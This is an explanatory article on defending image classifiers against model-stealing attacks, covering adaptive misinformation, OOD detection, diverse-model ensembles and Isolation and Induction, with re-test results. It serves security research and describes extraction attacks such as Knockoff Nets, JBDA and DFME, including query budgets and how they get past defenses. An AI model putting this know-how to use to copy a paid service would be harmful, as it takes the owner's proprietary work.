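# Misleading labels for out-of-distribution queries as a defense against model stealing

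## How is a classifier stolen through its answers?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs, recording its answers and training a new model on the resulting pairs. The target is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. A company runs the classifier on its own servers and charges customers for each query. Customers never see the model's parameters or training data, but each answer they receive is a label that someone training a rival model would otherwise have to pay people to write.

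According to Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, an attacker can use a stolen copy to run a competing service, craft inputs that fool the original, or extract information about the original's training data. The law may not help the owner much. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) write in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* that current legislation treats models as trade secrets, so owners cannot defend their ownership in court once a model has leaked.

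Thieves seldom have data like the classifier's training data, so they query the classifier with whatever they can find or make. One family of defenses tries to exploit this by giving correct labels to queries that resemble the training data and wrong labels to those that don't, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi call their version adaptive misinformation. Whether any such defense can work depends on how the classifier is stolen.

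### What the attacker can do

The classifier under attack is the target model, and the attacker's copy is the clone. (In the literature, the target is also called the "victim", and the clone a "knockoff", "substitute", "surrogate", "student" or "thief".) The attacker can submit any input and read the answer, but has no other access to the target, so its architecture, parameters and training set stay hidden. Kariyappa and Qureshi also assume that the attacker is "data-limited", meaning that he lacks a large collection of inputs representative of the target's task.

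A classifier usually answers with either a soft label, which gives a probability for every class, or a hard label, which names only the top class. Researchers disagree about which form commercial services usually return. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) write in *Data-Free Model Extraction* that most return probabilities, while Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) write in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* that most return only the top class. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) looked at two services that fell in between: Clarifai returned its ten best guesses, and Google Cloud Vision returned up to twenty.

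Queries cost money, which limits how many the attacker can send. Published attacks use from a few thousand to tens of millions of queries. Papers usually measure success by clone accuracy, the share of test inputs from the target's task that the clone classifies correctly. Some also report fidelity, which is how often the clone agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right.

### Where the queries come from

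The simplest source of queries is a surrogate dataset, a ready-made collection of other data. In the Knockoff Nets attack, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) drew random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and trained the clone on the target's soft labels for them. With 60,000 queries from either ImageNet or a second public collection, clones of four targets reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the targets' accuracy. The researchers also copied a commercial face-analysis service for about $30 in query fees, and their clones performed 0.76 to 0.82 times as well as the original.

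Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA) starts instead from a handful of real examples of the target's task. The attacker has the target label them, trains a first clone, and then alters each example x to make a new one:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(f′(x)))

Here f′ is the clone, L is its training loss and λ is a small step size. Each pixel moves slightly in the direction that raises the clone's loss. The target labels the new images, the clone trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. JBDA was built to trace the target's decision boundaries, where its answer changes from one class to another, and it is a weak way to copy a working product. *D-ADD* (2025) notes that JBDA's clones are much less accurate than those of other attacks, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that JBDA succeeds only on small datasets.

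Data-free attacks use no real images. In DFME, the attack of Truong and colleagues, a second network called a generator turns random noise into pictures. The attacker trains the clone to match the target's answers on these pictures, and trains the generator to produce pictures on which the clone and the target still give different answers. Training the generator requires estimating how a small change to a picture would alter the target's answer. The attacker cannot look inside the target, so he queries it with a picture and again with a copy changed slightly in a random direction, then estimates the slope from the difference between the two answers.

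All this probing makes DFME expensive. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles, the clone reached 88.1% accuracy after 20 million queries, against the target's 95.5%. At the one to two dollars per thousand queries that Orekondy and colleagues quote for image services, those queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000. The 88.1% may be somewhat optimistic, since a reproduction cited in a survey, *SoK* (2026), reached 81.13% with the same number of queries. *DiMEx* (2026) points out that part of the expense comes from the start of the attack, when the untrained generator produces pure noise. Its own attack starts with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator.

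### Why answers about unrelated images teach anything

A thief may be able to copy a classifier by querying it with images unrelated to its task. Kariyappa and Qureshi give the example of a thief who sends cat photographs to a classifier of dog breeds. The classifier might label a grey cat with a thick coat and pointed ears as 60% husky, 25% malamute and the rest other breeds. These labels are wrong for a cat, but they accurately show how the classifier responds to these features, which also separate one dog breed from another. The classifier is a fixed function from images to probabilities, and each answer gives its value at one more point. A clone that matches the function on enough varied cats may match it on dogs too.

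Knockoff Nets describes an attack on a classifier that distinguished 200 bird species with 76.5% accuracy. More than 90% of those species never appeared among the attacker's photographs. Orekondy and colleagues call the image-label pairs for these missing species "semantically incoherent". The clone still reached 68.0% accuracy on real birds.

There are limits, and Truong and colleagues measured some of them. They stole a CIFAR-10 classifier of 95.5% accuracy with three different surrogate datasets:

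| Images sent to the CIFAR-10 classifier | Best clone accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs, other classes) | 93.5% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 66.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 37.2% |

The difficulty of the task also matters. Querying a house-number classifier with random noise produced a clone with over 84% accuracy. For harder tasks, the attacker needs a broad collection of images that includes some relevant content. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans to query classifiers of everyday objects, birds and traffic signs, the clones scored between 3.9% and 41.9%.

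Some of the success of Knockoff Nets also comes from shared pre-training. Both target and clone started from networks already trained on ImageNet, so they had many visual features in common before the first query. Atli and colleagues tried the attack on a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch. The clone reached 0.73 times the target's accuracy, compared with 0.93 times for a target built on a pre-trained network. The two targets also differed in architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pre-training, but it suggests that the headline figures overstate how effective the attack is.

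### What the defender wants

The defender cannot control how the thief trains the clone. He controls only the answers, and he has paying customers who want correct ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi write his problem as a constrained optimization:

minimize E[Acc(f′(x))] subject to E[Acc(f(x))] ≥ T

In this formula, f is the defended service, f′ is the clone, and both averages run over inputs x from the defender's own task. The first average is clone accuracy. The second is benign accuracy, the accuracy that honest users get, and it must stay at or above a threshold T that the defender picks. Without this constraint, the defender could make the service very hard to steal by having it answer at random.

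The constraint covers only inputs from the task. A dog-breed service must give its customers correct answers about dogs, but the formula does not penalize a wrong answer about a cat. Defenses that mislead OOD queries rely on this. The constraint also assumes that honest customers do not send strange inputs, which may not hold for real customers.

### Why hiding the probabilities is not enough

A milder defense leaves every top answer correct but makes the probabilities less precise or removes them, so accuracy for benign users does not change. The thief's clone becomes less accurate, by an amount that varies widely. Against a classifier of 256 kinds of object, Orekondy and colleagues found that the clone lost about 1% of its accuracy when the probabilities were rounded to two decimals, and kept 76% to 84% of it when the classifier returned only the top label.

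Atli and colleagues saw heavier losses in some cases and almost none in others. Moving from soft to hard labels cut the accuracy of their bird clone from 54.8% to 18.0% and that of their 256-class object clone from 68.5% to 41.9%, but a clone that recognized 43 kinds of traffic sign fell only from 92.4% to 91.6%. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, since a single class name leaves out more information when there are hundreds of alternatives. The number of classes can't fully explain the difference, because their CIFAR-10 clone, which had only ten classes, lost 17.5 percentage points.

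Later attackers designed their methods for hard labels from the start. DFME's slope estimate fails when the target returns only its top class, because a slight change to a picture almost never changes that class. Sanyal and colleagues' attack, DFMS, uses the clone's slopes instead, which approximate the target's poorly at first and better as the clone learns. DFMS also penalizes the generator when its pictures fall mostly into a few classes, because a clone that sees hardly any examples of a class will not learn it. With artificial pictures of random shapes to start the generator's training, and about 8 million queries, the clone reached 84.51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the target's 95.59%. The clone's accuracy rose to 92.06% when the generator could imitate photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes.

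Eight million queries would be expensive and hard to hide, so a company has more reason to worry about an attacker with a small budget and some relevant pictures. Raj, Swaika and colleagues tested this case in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025). Their target model detected gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images with 90.16% accuracy. They sent it 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and received only hard labels. A clone trained on those labels reached 71.31% accuracy. This rose to 77.05% when the clone also learned from the unqueried frames, with labels guessed by models the researchers had already trained. Two radiologists had scored 70.0% and 68.3% on the task.

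A defense that leaves the top answer unchanged therefore still gives the attacker much of what they want. *FlowGuard* (2026) likewise criticizes several later defenses that distort the probabilities for not preventing extraction from hard labels. To hurt an attacker who reads only the top class, the service must sometimes return the wrong class, and the accuracy constraint means it must choose carefully when to do so.

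### What counts as out-of-distribution

The choice depends on whether an input is in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). An ID input comes from the same kind of data as the target model's training set, and an OOD input comes from a different kind. For the dog-breed classifier, a customer's new photograph of a beagle is ID and a photograph of a cat is OOD. The service does not know where an input came from, so it has to judge from the input alone. It does this with an OOD detector, a rule that scores how much a query differs from the training data and flags the query when the score passes a threshold.

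Kariyappa and Qureshi based their defense on the observation that all existing attacks "invariably" send OOD queries. The strength of this claim depends on how different data must be to count as OOD, which the literature has not settled. Kariyappa and Qureshi count CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, although Truong and colleagues point out that both sets come from the same larger collection of images. Raj and colleagues call their ultrasound frames OOD, although the frames show the same organ and disease as the target's training images. Random noise also counts as OOD, and a detector that catches it may well miss the ultrasound frames.

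Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks more finely, into four groups based on the attacker's data. The first group uses original data, from the same distribution as the training set. The second uses "problem-domain" data, which has the same context but a different distribution. The third uses data from outside the problem domain, and the fourth uses no real data. The ultrasound frames would belong in the second group. Oliynyk and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the threat models in the 47 papers they sorted, because only a small fraction of the papers stated one explicitly, and in some of those the experiments did not follow it.

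The important cases for a defender are queries near the border between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data. An attacker may gather or generate in-distribution proxy data, which closely resembles the training data but isn't part of it. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider this likely enough to call the assumption that attackers send OOD queries "increasingly unreliable".

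## How does adaptive misinformation choose and answer suspicious queries?

Kariyappa and Qureshi treat a query as suspicious when the target model gives no class a high probability. The customer then receives an answer from a second network that the defender has trained to be wrong. Other queries receive the target model's true answer. The service keeps no record of past queries, so an honest customer who sends an unusual picture gets the same false answer as a thief would.

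### Scoring a query

The last step of a neural classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), written y_max below. The OOD detector compares it with a threshold τ:

x counts as ID if y_max > τ, and as OOD otherwise

The rule comes from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel. It relies on the fact that classifiers tend to put most of the probability on one class when an input resembles their training data, and to spread it out otherwise. At τ = 0.90, the rule would flag the grey cat that the dog-breed classifier labeled 60% husky, while a clear photograph of a beagle might score 0.98 and pass. The check adds almost no computation, since the classifier already computes the probabilities.

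Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the idea on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They plotted the MSP of held-out CIFAR-10 images, which represented honest queries, beside the MSP of CIFAR-100 photographs from a Knockoff Nets attack and of synthetic images from JBDA. The honest images mostly scored high, and both sets of attack images scored lower. But the honest images came from the same collection as the training images, which makes them about the easiest honest queries a detector could get, and real customers also send blurred and badly framed photographs.

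### Training the classifier to be unsure

A classifier can also give a high probability to a picture unlike anything in its training data, and the MSP rule misses such pictures. To reduce these misses, Kariyappa and Qureshi train the target model with outlier exposure, a method that Hendrycks published with two other colleagues. The defender collects images from outside the task, called outliers, and adds a term for them to the training loss:

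E_ID[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E_out[L(f(x′), U)]

The first term is the ordinary loss on training images x with correct labels y. In the second, x′ is an outlier and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. If L is the usual cross-entropy and there are K classes, the loss for one outlier is −(1/K) Σ log f_k(x′), which is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. A classifier of 17 flower species that minimized this outlier loss would give an outlier a top probability of about 6%, far below any sensible threshold.

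The defender doesn't know which images an attacker will send, so outlier exposure helps only if the classifier's uncertainty carries over from the chosen outliers to other unfamiliar images. Outlier exposure also requires the owner to retrain a finished classifier. The owner could apply the MSP rule without retraining, but would probably get a weaker detector.

### The network that gives wrong answers

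The false answers come from the misinformation model, f̂. The defender trains it on the same labeled images as the target, but with a loss that rewards error:

loss = E_ID[−log(1 − f̂(x, y))]

Here f̂(x, y) is the probability that the misinformation model gives to the correct class y. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 2.3 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and about 0.05 when it is 0.05. Ordinary cross-entropy, −log f(x, y), falls as the probability of the correct class rises. Kariyappa and Qureshi called their version a "reverse cross entropy loss" in their 2019 preprint.

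The loss penalizes f̂ only for giving the correct class a high probability, so f̂ can favor any wrong class. For a photograph of a husky, the misinformation model might answer beagle or poodle. For the grey cat, it will probably avoid husky too, because the cat has some of the features for which f̂ learned to give husky a low probability. This is not guaranteed, since the training images include no cats and a cat has no correct breed.

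### Blending the two answers

The service combines the networks in a weighted average:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(ν(y_max − τ)))

The customer receives y′. The weight α is near 0 when y_max is well above the threshold and near 1 when y_max is well below it, and ν controls how abruptly α changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000 in all their experiments, which makes the change very abrupt.

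With τ = 0.90, a query with a y_max of 0.91 gives an α of about 0.00005, so the customer gets almost exactly the target's answer. At 0.901, α is about 0.27, and at 0.899 it is about 0.73. At 0.89 it is about 0.99995, and the answer is almost pure misinformation. Because α drops from 0.99 to 0.01 while y_max rises by less than 0.01, the defense in practice switches between the two answers instead of blending them.

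Even for the few queries with confidence near the threshold, one model usually determines the top label. When the target's confidence is 0.901, the target alone contributes 0.73 × 0.901, or 0.66, to its top class. No other class can exceed 0.34, whatever f̂ answers, so the top label stays correct. A little below the threshold, f̂ usually determines the label instead.

Raising τ flags more queries, which increases protection but reduces benign accuracy. For example, a query with a top probability of 0.93 passes at τ = 0.90 but fails at τ = 0.95. Kariyappa and Qureshi write that lowering τ catches more OOD queries, which contradicts their own rule. This looks like a slip in the text, and it does not affect the formulas.

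Raising τ also flags more honest queries. A blurred photograph that could show a husky or a malamute may score 0.55 for husky, and at τ = 0.90 the user gets a false answer even if husky was right. The loss in benign accuracy is smaller than the share of honest queries flagged, because the target model would have got some of them wrong anyway.

Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that this kind of defense does not suit applications that use the classifier's probabilities in later processing. For example, if a clinic sends every scan that the classifier is uncertain about to a specialist, the defense would give the clinic misinformation about those scans.

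### The original tests

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense on four image classifiers. For each one, they trained the detector on outliers from a different dataset than the attacker's queries.

| Target's task | Target's accuracy | Defender's outliers | Attacker's surrogate dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | EMNIST Letters |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 91.5% | KMNIST | EMNIST (letters and digits) |
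| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 93.6% | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| Flowers-17 (flower species) | 98.2% | Indoor67 (indoor scenes) | ImageNet |

In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker sent 50,000 of these surrogate images. In the JBDA attack, he started with 150 real examples and altered them over six rounds. If each round doubles the collection, he ends with 9,600 images. The researchers helped the attacker by giving his clone the same architecture as the target and, on CIFAR-10 and Flowers-17, starting it from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

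"Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation" compares adaptive misinformation with two earlier defenses that alter the probabilities for every query. Deceptive perturbation, by Taesung Lee and colleagues, distorts the probabilities but never changes the top class. Against a thief who trained on the top class alone, the defense did only slightly better than leaving the model undefended.

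Prediction poisoning, by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, mixes every true answer with a poisoned one, η:

y′ = (1 − α) f(x) + α η

The formula looks like the one for adaptive misinformation, but here α is a constant that the defender picks and applies to every query, honest or suspicious. The defender computes η for each query so that training on the mixed answer moves the clone's parameters in a direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give.

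Raising α quickly makes the service less accurate for honest customers. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's tests, the poisoned service's accuracy fell to zero, while clones of the MNIST and Flowers-17 classifiers still scored close to 50%. A clone can be more accurate than the service it copies because the poisoned answer still contains the true one. Suppose the target model gives "7" a probability of 98% for an image of a digit, the misleading answer gives "1" 100%, and α is 0.55. The customer sees "1" ranked first, but "7" still has 44%, and a clone can learn from that.

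Adaptive misinformation replaces almost all of the true answer to a flagged query, so it leaks much less of that answer than prediction poisoning does. Kariyappa and Qureshi confirmed this on MNIST by measuring the Hellinger distance between the true answers and the answers each defense returned. This distance runs from 0 for identical probability distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it was larger under adaptive misinformation.

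The most striking result was on Flowers-17, where a Knockoff Nets clone reached 14.3% accuracy against adaptive misinformation and 63.6% against prediction poisoning. Guessing among the 17 species would score about 6%. But both figures apply when the defense has lowered the service's own accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%, which raises the error rate for honest customers from under 2% to about 9%. Few companies would accept that. The paper's headline claim, that the defense cuts clone accuracy by up to 40% and lowers accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%, must refer to other points on its curves. The Hellinger comparison also used a heavily defended service, with 92% accuracy on a digit task where the undefended model scored 99.4%.

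Adaptive misinformation had less of an advantage against JBDA. When the attacker trained on hard labels, the defense was only comparable to prediction poisoning or slightly better.

### The inventors' own re-test

A year later, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, compared adaptive misinformation with a new defense, an ensemble of networks that give different predictions on OOD inputs. They set adaptive misinformation to have about the same benign accuracy as the ensemble, which lowered accuracy for honest users by less than half a percentage point. Against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries, adaptive misinformation cut clone accuracy from 69.9% to 27.2% on Flowers-17, but only from 85.4% to 77.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.0% to 51% on CIFAR-100. Clone accuracy fell from 90.2% to 83.5% on MNIST and from 34.8% to 27.5% on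 FashionMNIST.

The large drop in the clone's accuracy on Flowers-17 supports the original headline claim, but only as a maximum. On the other four tasks, accuracy fell by between 2 and 8 percentage points.

In the second set of experiments, the Flowers-17 attacker sent indoor scenes instead of ImageNet photographs, and the defender gave up much less benign accuracy. Either change could help explain why the clone reached 27.2% rather than 14.3%. For MNIST, the attacker sent pictures of clothing instead of letters. For FashionMNIST, the attacker sent digits, but this attack was already failing without any defense, so the 7 points it lost are weak evidence that the defense works.

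The comparison is closest on CIFAR-10, since the attacker used CIFAR-100 both times, but the target had a different architecture and the clone no longer started from a pre-trained network. Kariyappa and colleagues do not give the threshold or the outliers they used for adaptive misinformation. The outliers matter because a detector trained on indoor scenes would have an unfair advantage against an attacker who sends indoor scenes.

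### Later re-tests

Other researchers have since tested the defense against the same attack. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) covers four of the five tasks, and *QUEEN* (2024) includes CIFAR-10 with τ = 0.3. The table lists their results alongside those from 2021. It also shows the clone's accuracy when the service returns only hard labels, which does not reduce accuracy for honest users.

| Target's task | Year of test | Clone, no defense | Clone, hard labels only | Clone, adaptive misinformation |
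|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2021 | 90.2% | 61.2% | 83.5% |
| MNIST | 2023 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 2021 | 34.8% | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| FashionMNIST | 2023 | 71.6% | 58.0% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | 85.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2023 | 79.6% | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | 87.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2021 | 53.0% | 28.5% | 51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2023 | 50.9% | 27.4% | 24.1% |
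| Flowers-17 | 2021 | 69.9% | 56.3% | 27.2% |

The defense was clearly better than hard labels in three of the ten rows, worse in four, and within about a point in the other three. A company that doesn't need to publish probabilities might get much of the same protection by returning only hard labels, or it could use both measures. In the 2023 test, an attacker who trained on hard labels from a service with adaptive misinformation got clones with 63.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.0% on CIFAR-100, lower than with either measure alone.

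All of these tests come from researchers presenting a rival defense, who had little reason to tune adaptive misinformation carefully. Still, the three CIFAR-10 results are fairly consistent, with the clone losing between 4 and 8 points. In the 2024 test, the defense lowered benign accuracy from 92.7% to 90.2%.

The CIFAR-100 results are much further apart. The clone lost 2 points in 2021 and almost 27 in 2023, although the attacker sent CIFAR-10 images both times. The most likely reason is that the defender gave up more accuracy in 2023. The service lost 1.6 points of benign accuracy that year, whereas in 2021 the researchers matched it to an ensemble that lost almost none. With 100 classes and a target that is right only three times in four, many honest queries have a low top probability. To avoid misleading those customers, a defender has to set τ low, which also lets most of the attacker's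 queries pass. Differences in outlier data may also have played a part.

The defense also does poorly against JBDA. In the 2023 test, when the attacker used soft labels, the defense barely changed the accuracy of three of the four JBDA clones, and the fourth, the MNIST clone, improved from 73.0% to 81.2%. *Isolation and Induction* attributes the poor results to the attack's starting images, which come from the target's own training set, so the altered copies stay close to that data.

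### Against attackers with no real data

In *Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adaptive misinformation had little effect on seven data-free attacks, even though their queries, which a generator makes from noise, might seem the easiest to flag. The attacks could send 20 million queries to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers and 10 million to the CIFAR-100 classifier. On CIFAR-10, the defense lowered the accuracy of DFME's clone from 88.1% to 82.0%, and that of the clone from DisGUIDE, the strongest attack, from 94.0% to 88.2%. Across all seven attacks, the clones lost 2.6 to 7.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 to 4.1 points on ImageNet. The defense also lowered the ImageNet service's own accuracy by 2.3 points, so for several of the attacks, honest customers lost more accuracy than the thief did.

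The number of queries may be part of the reason. If a tenth of 20 million pictures get past the detector, the attacker still collects two million true answers, forty times as many as the Knockoff Nets attack used. The generator also trains on the service's responses, so over time it may produce more pictures that pass.

These tests also reverse the original comparison with prediction poisoning. On all three datasets and against all seven attacks, Yang and colleagues found that prediction poisoning left the attacker with a worse clone than adaptive misinformation did, and reduced benign accuracy less. Their service returned soft labels, which suits a defense that distorts probabilities. Sanyal and colleagues point out that prediction poisoning fails when the attacker has only hard labels. In the 2024 CIFAR-10 test, *QUEEN* reports that a Knockoff Nets attacker who kept only the top label got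 a clone with 83.8% accuracy, with or without prediction poisoning. Adaptive misinformation, which can change the top label, lowered the clone's accuracy to 82.1%.

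## What other defenses mislead queries unlike the training data?

Adaptive misinformation first flags suspicious queries and then answers them falsely. Later defenses change one or both of these steps. Two have no detector and instead train the classifier to give contradictory or useless answers to inputs unlike the training data. Three others keep a detector but score queries differently, and they return random answers, poisoned answers or the output of a deliberately disturbed network.

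### Five networks that agree only on familiar inputs

The ensemble of diverse models, by Kariyappa and colleagues, consists of five networks that do the same classification task, and it sends each query to just one of them. The five nearly always agree on ID inputs, so an honest customer is unaffected by which one replies. But they disagree on OOD inputs, so a thief who sends many similar pictures gets inconsistent labels.

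The defender trains the five networks together on labeled ID images and unlabeled outliers. On the ID images, each network has the ordinary cross-entropy loss. On the outliers, the loss depends on how similar the networks' answers are to one another. Each answer is a list of probabilities, which can be treated as a vector. The cosine similarity (CS) of two such vectors is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no class. For example, the answers (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.22. The coherence of the ensemble on an input is the highest similarity between any two of its answers:

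coherence = max CS(y_a, y_b) over all pairs of networks a, b

Low coherence means that even the two closest answers are far apart. The maximum is awkward to train on, because it isn't smooth: it depends on one pair at a time and can switch suddenly to another. Kariyappa and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation, the diversity loss:

diversity loss = log Σ exp(CS(y_a, y_b)), summed over all pairs

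Five networks make ten pairs. If all five give the same output for an outlier, every similarity is 1 and the diversity loss is log(10e), or about 3.30. If each puts all its probability on a different class, every similarity is 0 and the loss is log 10, or about 2.30. The full training loss is the average cross-entropy plus the weighted diversity loss. The researchers chose the weight so that benign accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

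The diversity loss pushes the networks toward confident answers that contradict each other. This is almost the opposite of outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure. If five networks all spread their probability evenly, their coherence would be 1, the worst possible value.

### Choosing which network answers

The ensemble computes a hash of each picture, a number that depends only on the picture's content, and uses it to pick a network. If the service picked a network at random each time, a thief could send the same picture repeatedly and average the answers. Kariyappa and colleagues use a perceptual hash, which usually gives the same value to pictures that look alike. An ordinary cryptographic hash would not help much, because changing a single pixel changes the hash and may bring in a different network.

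Their hash comes from a small classifier that the defender trains on a secret, unrelated task. For the photograph classifiers in their tests, the secret task was reading house numbers. If the hash network's top class is c, numbered from 0 to 9, and p is its probability, then:

H(x) = 2c + ⌊2(10p − 1)/9⌋, and the network that answers is number 1 + (H(x) mod 5)

Suppose the hash network classifies a photograph of a cat as a 7. If p is 0.80, the hash is 15 and network 1 answers. If p is 0.50, the hash is 14 and network 5 answers. The hash only needs to be stable and hard to guess, so it doesn't matter that a cat is not a digit.

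Keeping the hash secret matters because each network on its own is an ordinary classifier. A thief who knew the hash could sort queries by network and train a clone on just one network's answers.

### An example with two networks

The following example, with two classes and two networks, is similar to the toy problem Kariyappa and colleagues use to illustrate the defense. Each input is a pair (u, v). In in-distribution data, v is close to 0, and the correct class is red when u is near −1 and blue when u is near 1. An undefended classifier predicts blue whenever u > 0. In the ensemble, network A predicts blue whenever u + v > 0, and network B predicts blue whenever u − v > 0. Both networks classify in-distribution data correctly because v is too small to affect the result.

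The thief has no honest data, so he sends points with v = 5:

| Query (u, v) | Undefended classifier | Network A | Network B | Network the hash picks | Answer sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 5) | red | blue | red | A | blue |
| (−1, 5) | red | blue | red | B | red |
| (1, 5) | blue | blue | red | B | red |
| (2, 5) | blue | blue | red | A | blue |

The thief can see from the undefended classifier's answers that the color changes somewhere between u = −1 and u = 1, which is all he needs to know. The ensemble's answers depend on the hash and not on u. If he sends more points with v = 5, about half the answers will be blue at every value of u, so training a clone on them does not push its boundary toward u = 0.

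If the thief knew which answers came from network A, he could query more widely and find A's boundary, the line u + v = 0. A clone with that boundary would classify honest data correctly.

### How well the ensemble works

Kariyappa and colleagues tested the ensemble against Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. The table shows clone accuracy:

| Target's task | Soft labels, no defense | Soft labels, ensemble | Hard labels, no defense | Hard labels, ensemble |
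|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.18% | 51.34% | 61.20% | 41.25% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.76% | 15.28% | 28.60% | 15.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.39% | 68.50% | 73.64% | 54.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.04% | 41.16% | 28.50% | 24.69% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.85% | 30.15% | 56.25% | 28.68% |

The defense still works when the thief sees only the top class, because the networks predict different top classes. It reduces accuracy for honest users very little. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 94.83% to 94.35%. When the two defenses were about equally accurate for honest users, clones of the ensemble were 9 to 32 points less accurate on four of the tasks than clones of a service with adaptive misinformation, but 3 points more accurate on Flowers-17.

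Five networks trained without the diversity loss would also disagree sometimes. Kariyappa and colleagues tested such an ensemble and found that it gave little protection on four of the tasks. On CIFAR-10, for example, the clone still reached 84.25% accuracy. The exception was Flowers-17, where the ordinary ensemble lowered clone accuracy from 69.85% to 54.78%, so more than a third of the defense's effect on that task came from having several networks.

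The ensemble is much less effective against JBDA, whose queries stay close to the training data, where the networks agree. With soft labels, the ensemble lowered the JBDA clone's accuracy from 88.48% to 79.04% on MNIST and by less than one point on the other four tasks. The attack was already failing without a defense on the two CIFAR tasks and Flowers-17.

The choice of outliers may have made the defense look more effective in the CIFAR experiments than it is. The defender took the outliers from Tiny Images, the large collection from which both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were selected. The thief attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images, so the defender had trained the networks to disagree about images from the same source as the thief's queries.

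A later test fits this suspicion. *Isolation and Induction* re-tested the ensemble with outliers from TinyImageNet, a different collection despite the similar name. With soft labels, the defense lowered the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 17 in the original test. The networks were also different, so the outliers may not fully explain the smaller drop. On MNIST, the defense barely lowered the clone's accuracy, from 99.39% to 98.90%. The thief sent handwritten letters in this test and pictures of clothing in the original. Letters look much more like digits than clothing does, so classifiers that disagree about a shirt may well agree on a letter, for example by labeling an S as a 5.

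The ensemble takes about five times as much training and memory as a single network. Answering one query takes little extra computation, since only one of the five networks runs and the hash network adds about 2.5% for CIFAR-10. But services often process queries in batches, and the published code runs each batch through all five networks. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest that a data center could put the networks on different machines and route each query to the right one.

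### Training one network to give useless answers

*Isolation and Induction* describes how to get a similar effect from a single network, which runs exactly as fast as an undefended one. While training the target, the defender keeps a clone that stands in for the thief's copy and is used in two extra loss terms.

The first term, induction, applies to outliers. A clone learns from the gap between its own answer and the target's, so the defender trains the target to give nearly the same answer as the stand-in clone. If both label a cat picture 40% husky, 30% beagle and 30% poodle, the stand-in learns nothing from it. The loss measures this gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. It also penalizes the size of the gradient that the gap produces.

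The second term, isolation, applies to ID images. It compares two directions for updating the stand-in clone's parameters, one computed from the target's answer and one from the correct label. The defender minimizes the cosine similarity of the two directions, so that learning from the target's answers moves a clone away from where the correct labels would take it. This conflicts with the ordinary loss, which trains the target to match the correct labels. When two of the losses would move the target's parameters in opposing directions, training removes the part of each update that opposes the other.

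With this method, an OOD query gets an answer that would have taught the stand-in clone very little, though the answer isn't necessarily wrong. The defense depends on the thief's clone learning in much the same way as the stand-in, even though it will start from different parameters.

The researchers compared their defense with the ensemble under the same Knockoff Nets attack. In each cell, the first figure is clone accuracy with soft labels and the second is with hard labels:

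| Target's task | No defense | Ensemble of diverse models | Isolation and Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% / 98.8% | 98.9% / 97.4% | 89.0% / 95.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 71.6% / 58.0% | 21.4% / 15.9% | 20.1% / 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6% / 69.6% | 72.3% / 62.3% | 69.5% / 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.9% / 27.4% | 43.8% / 20.5% | 9.7% / 22.0% |

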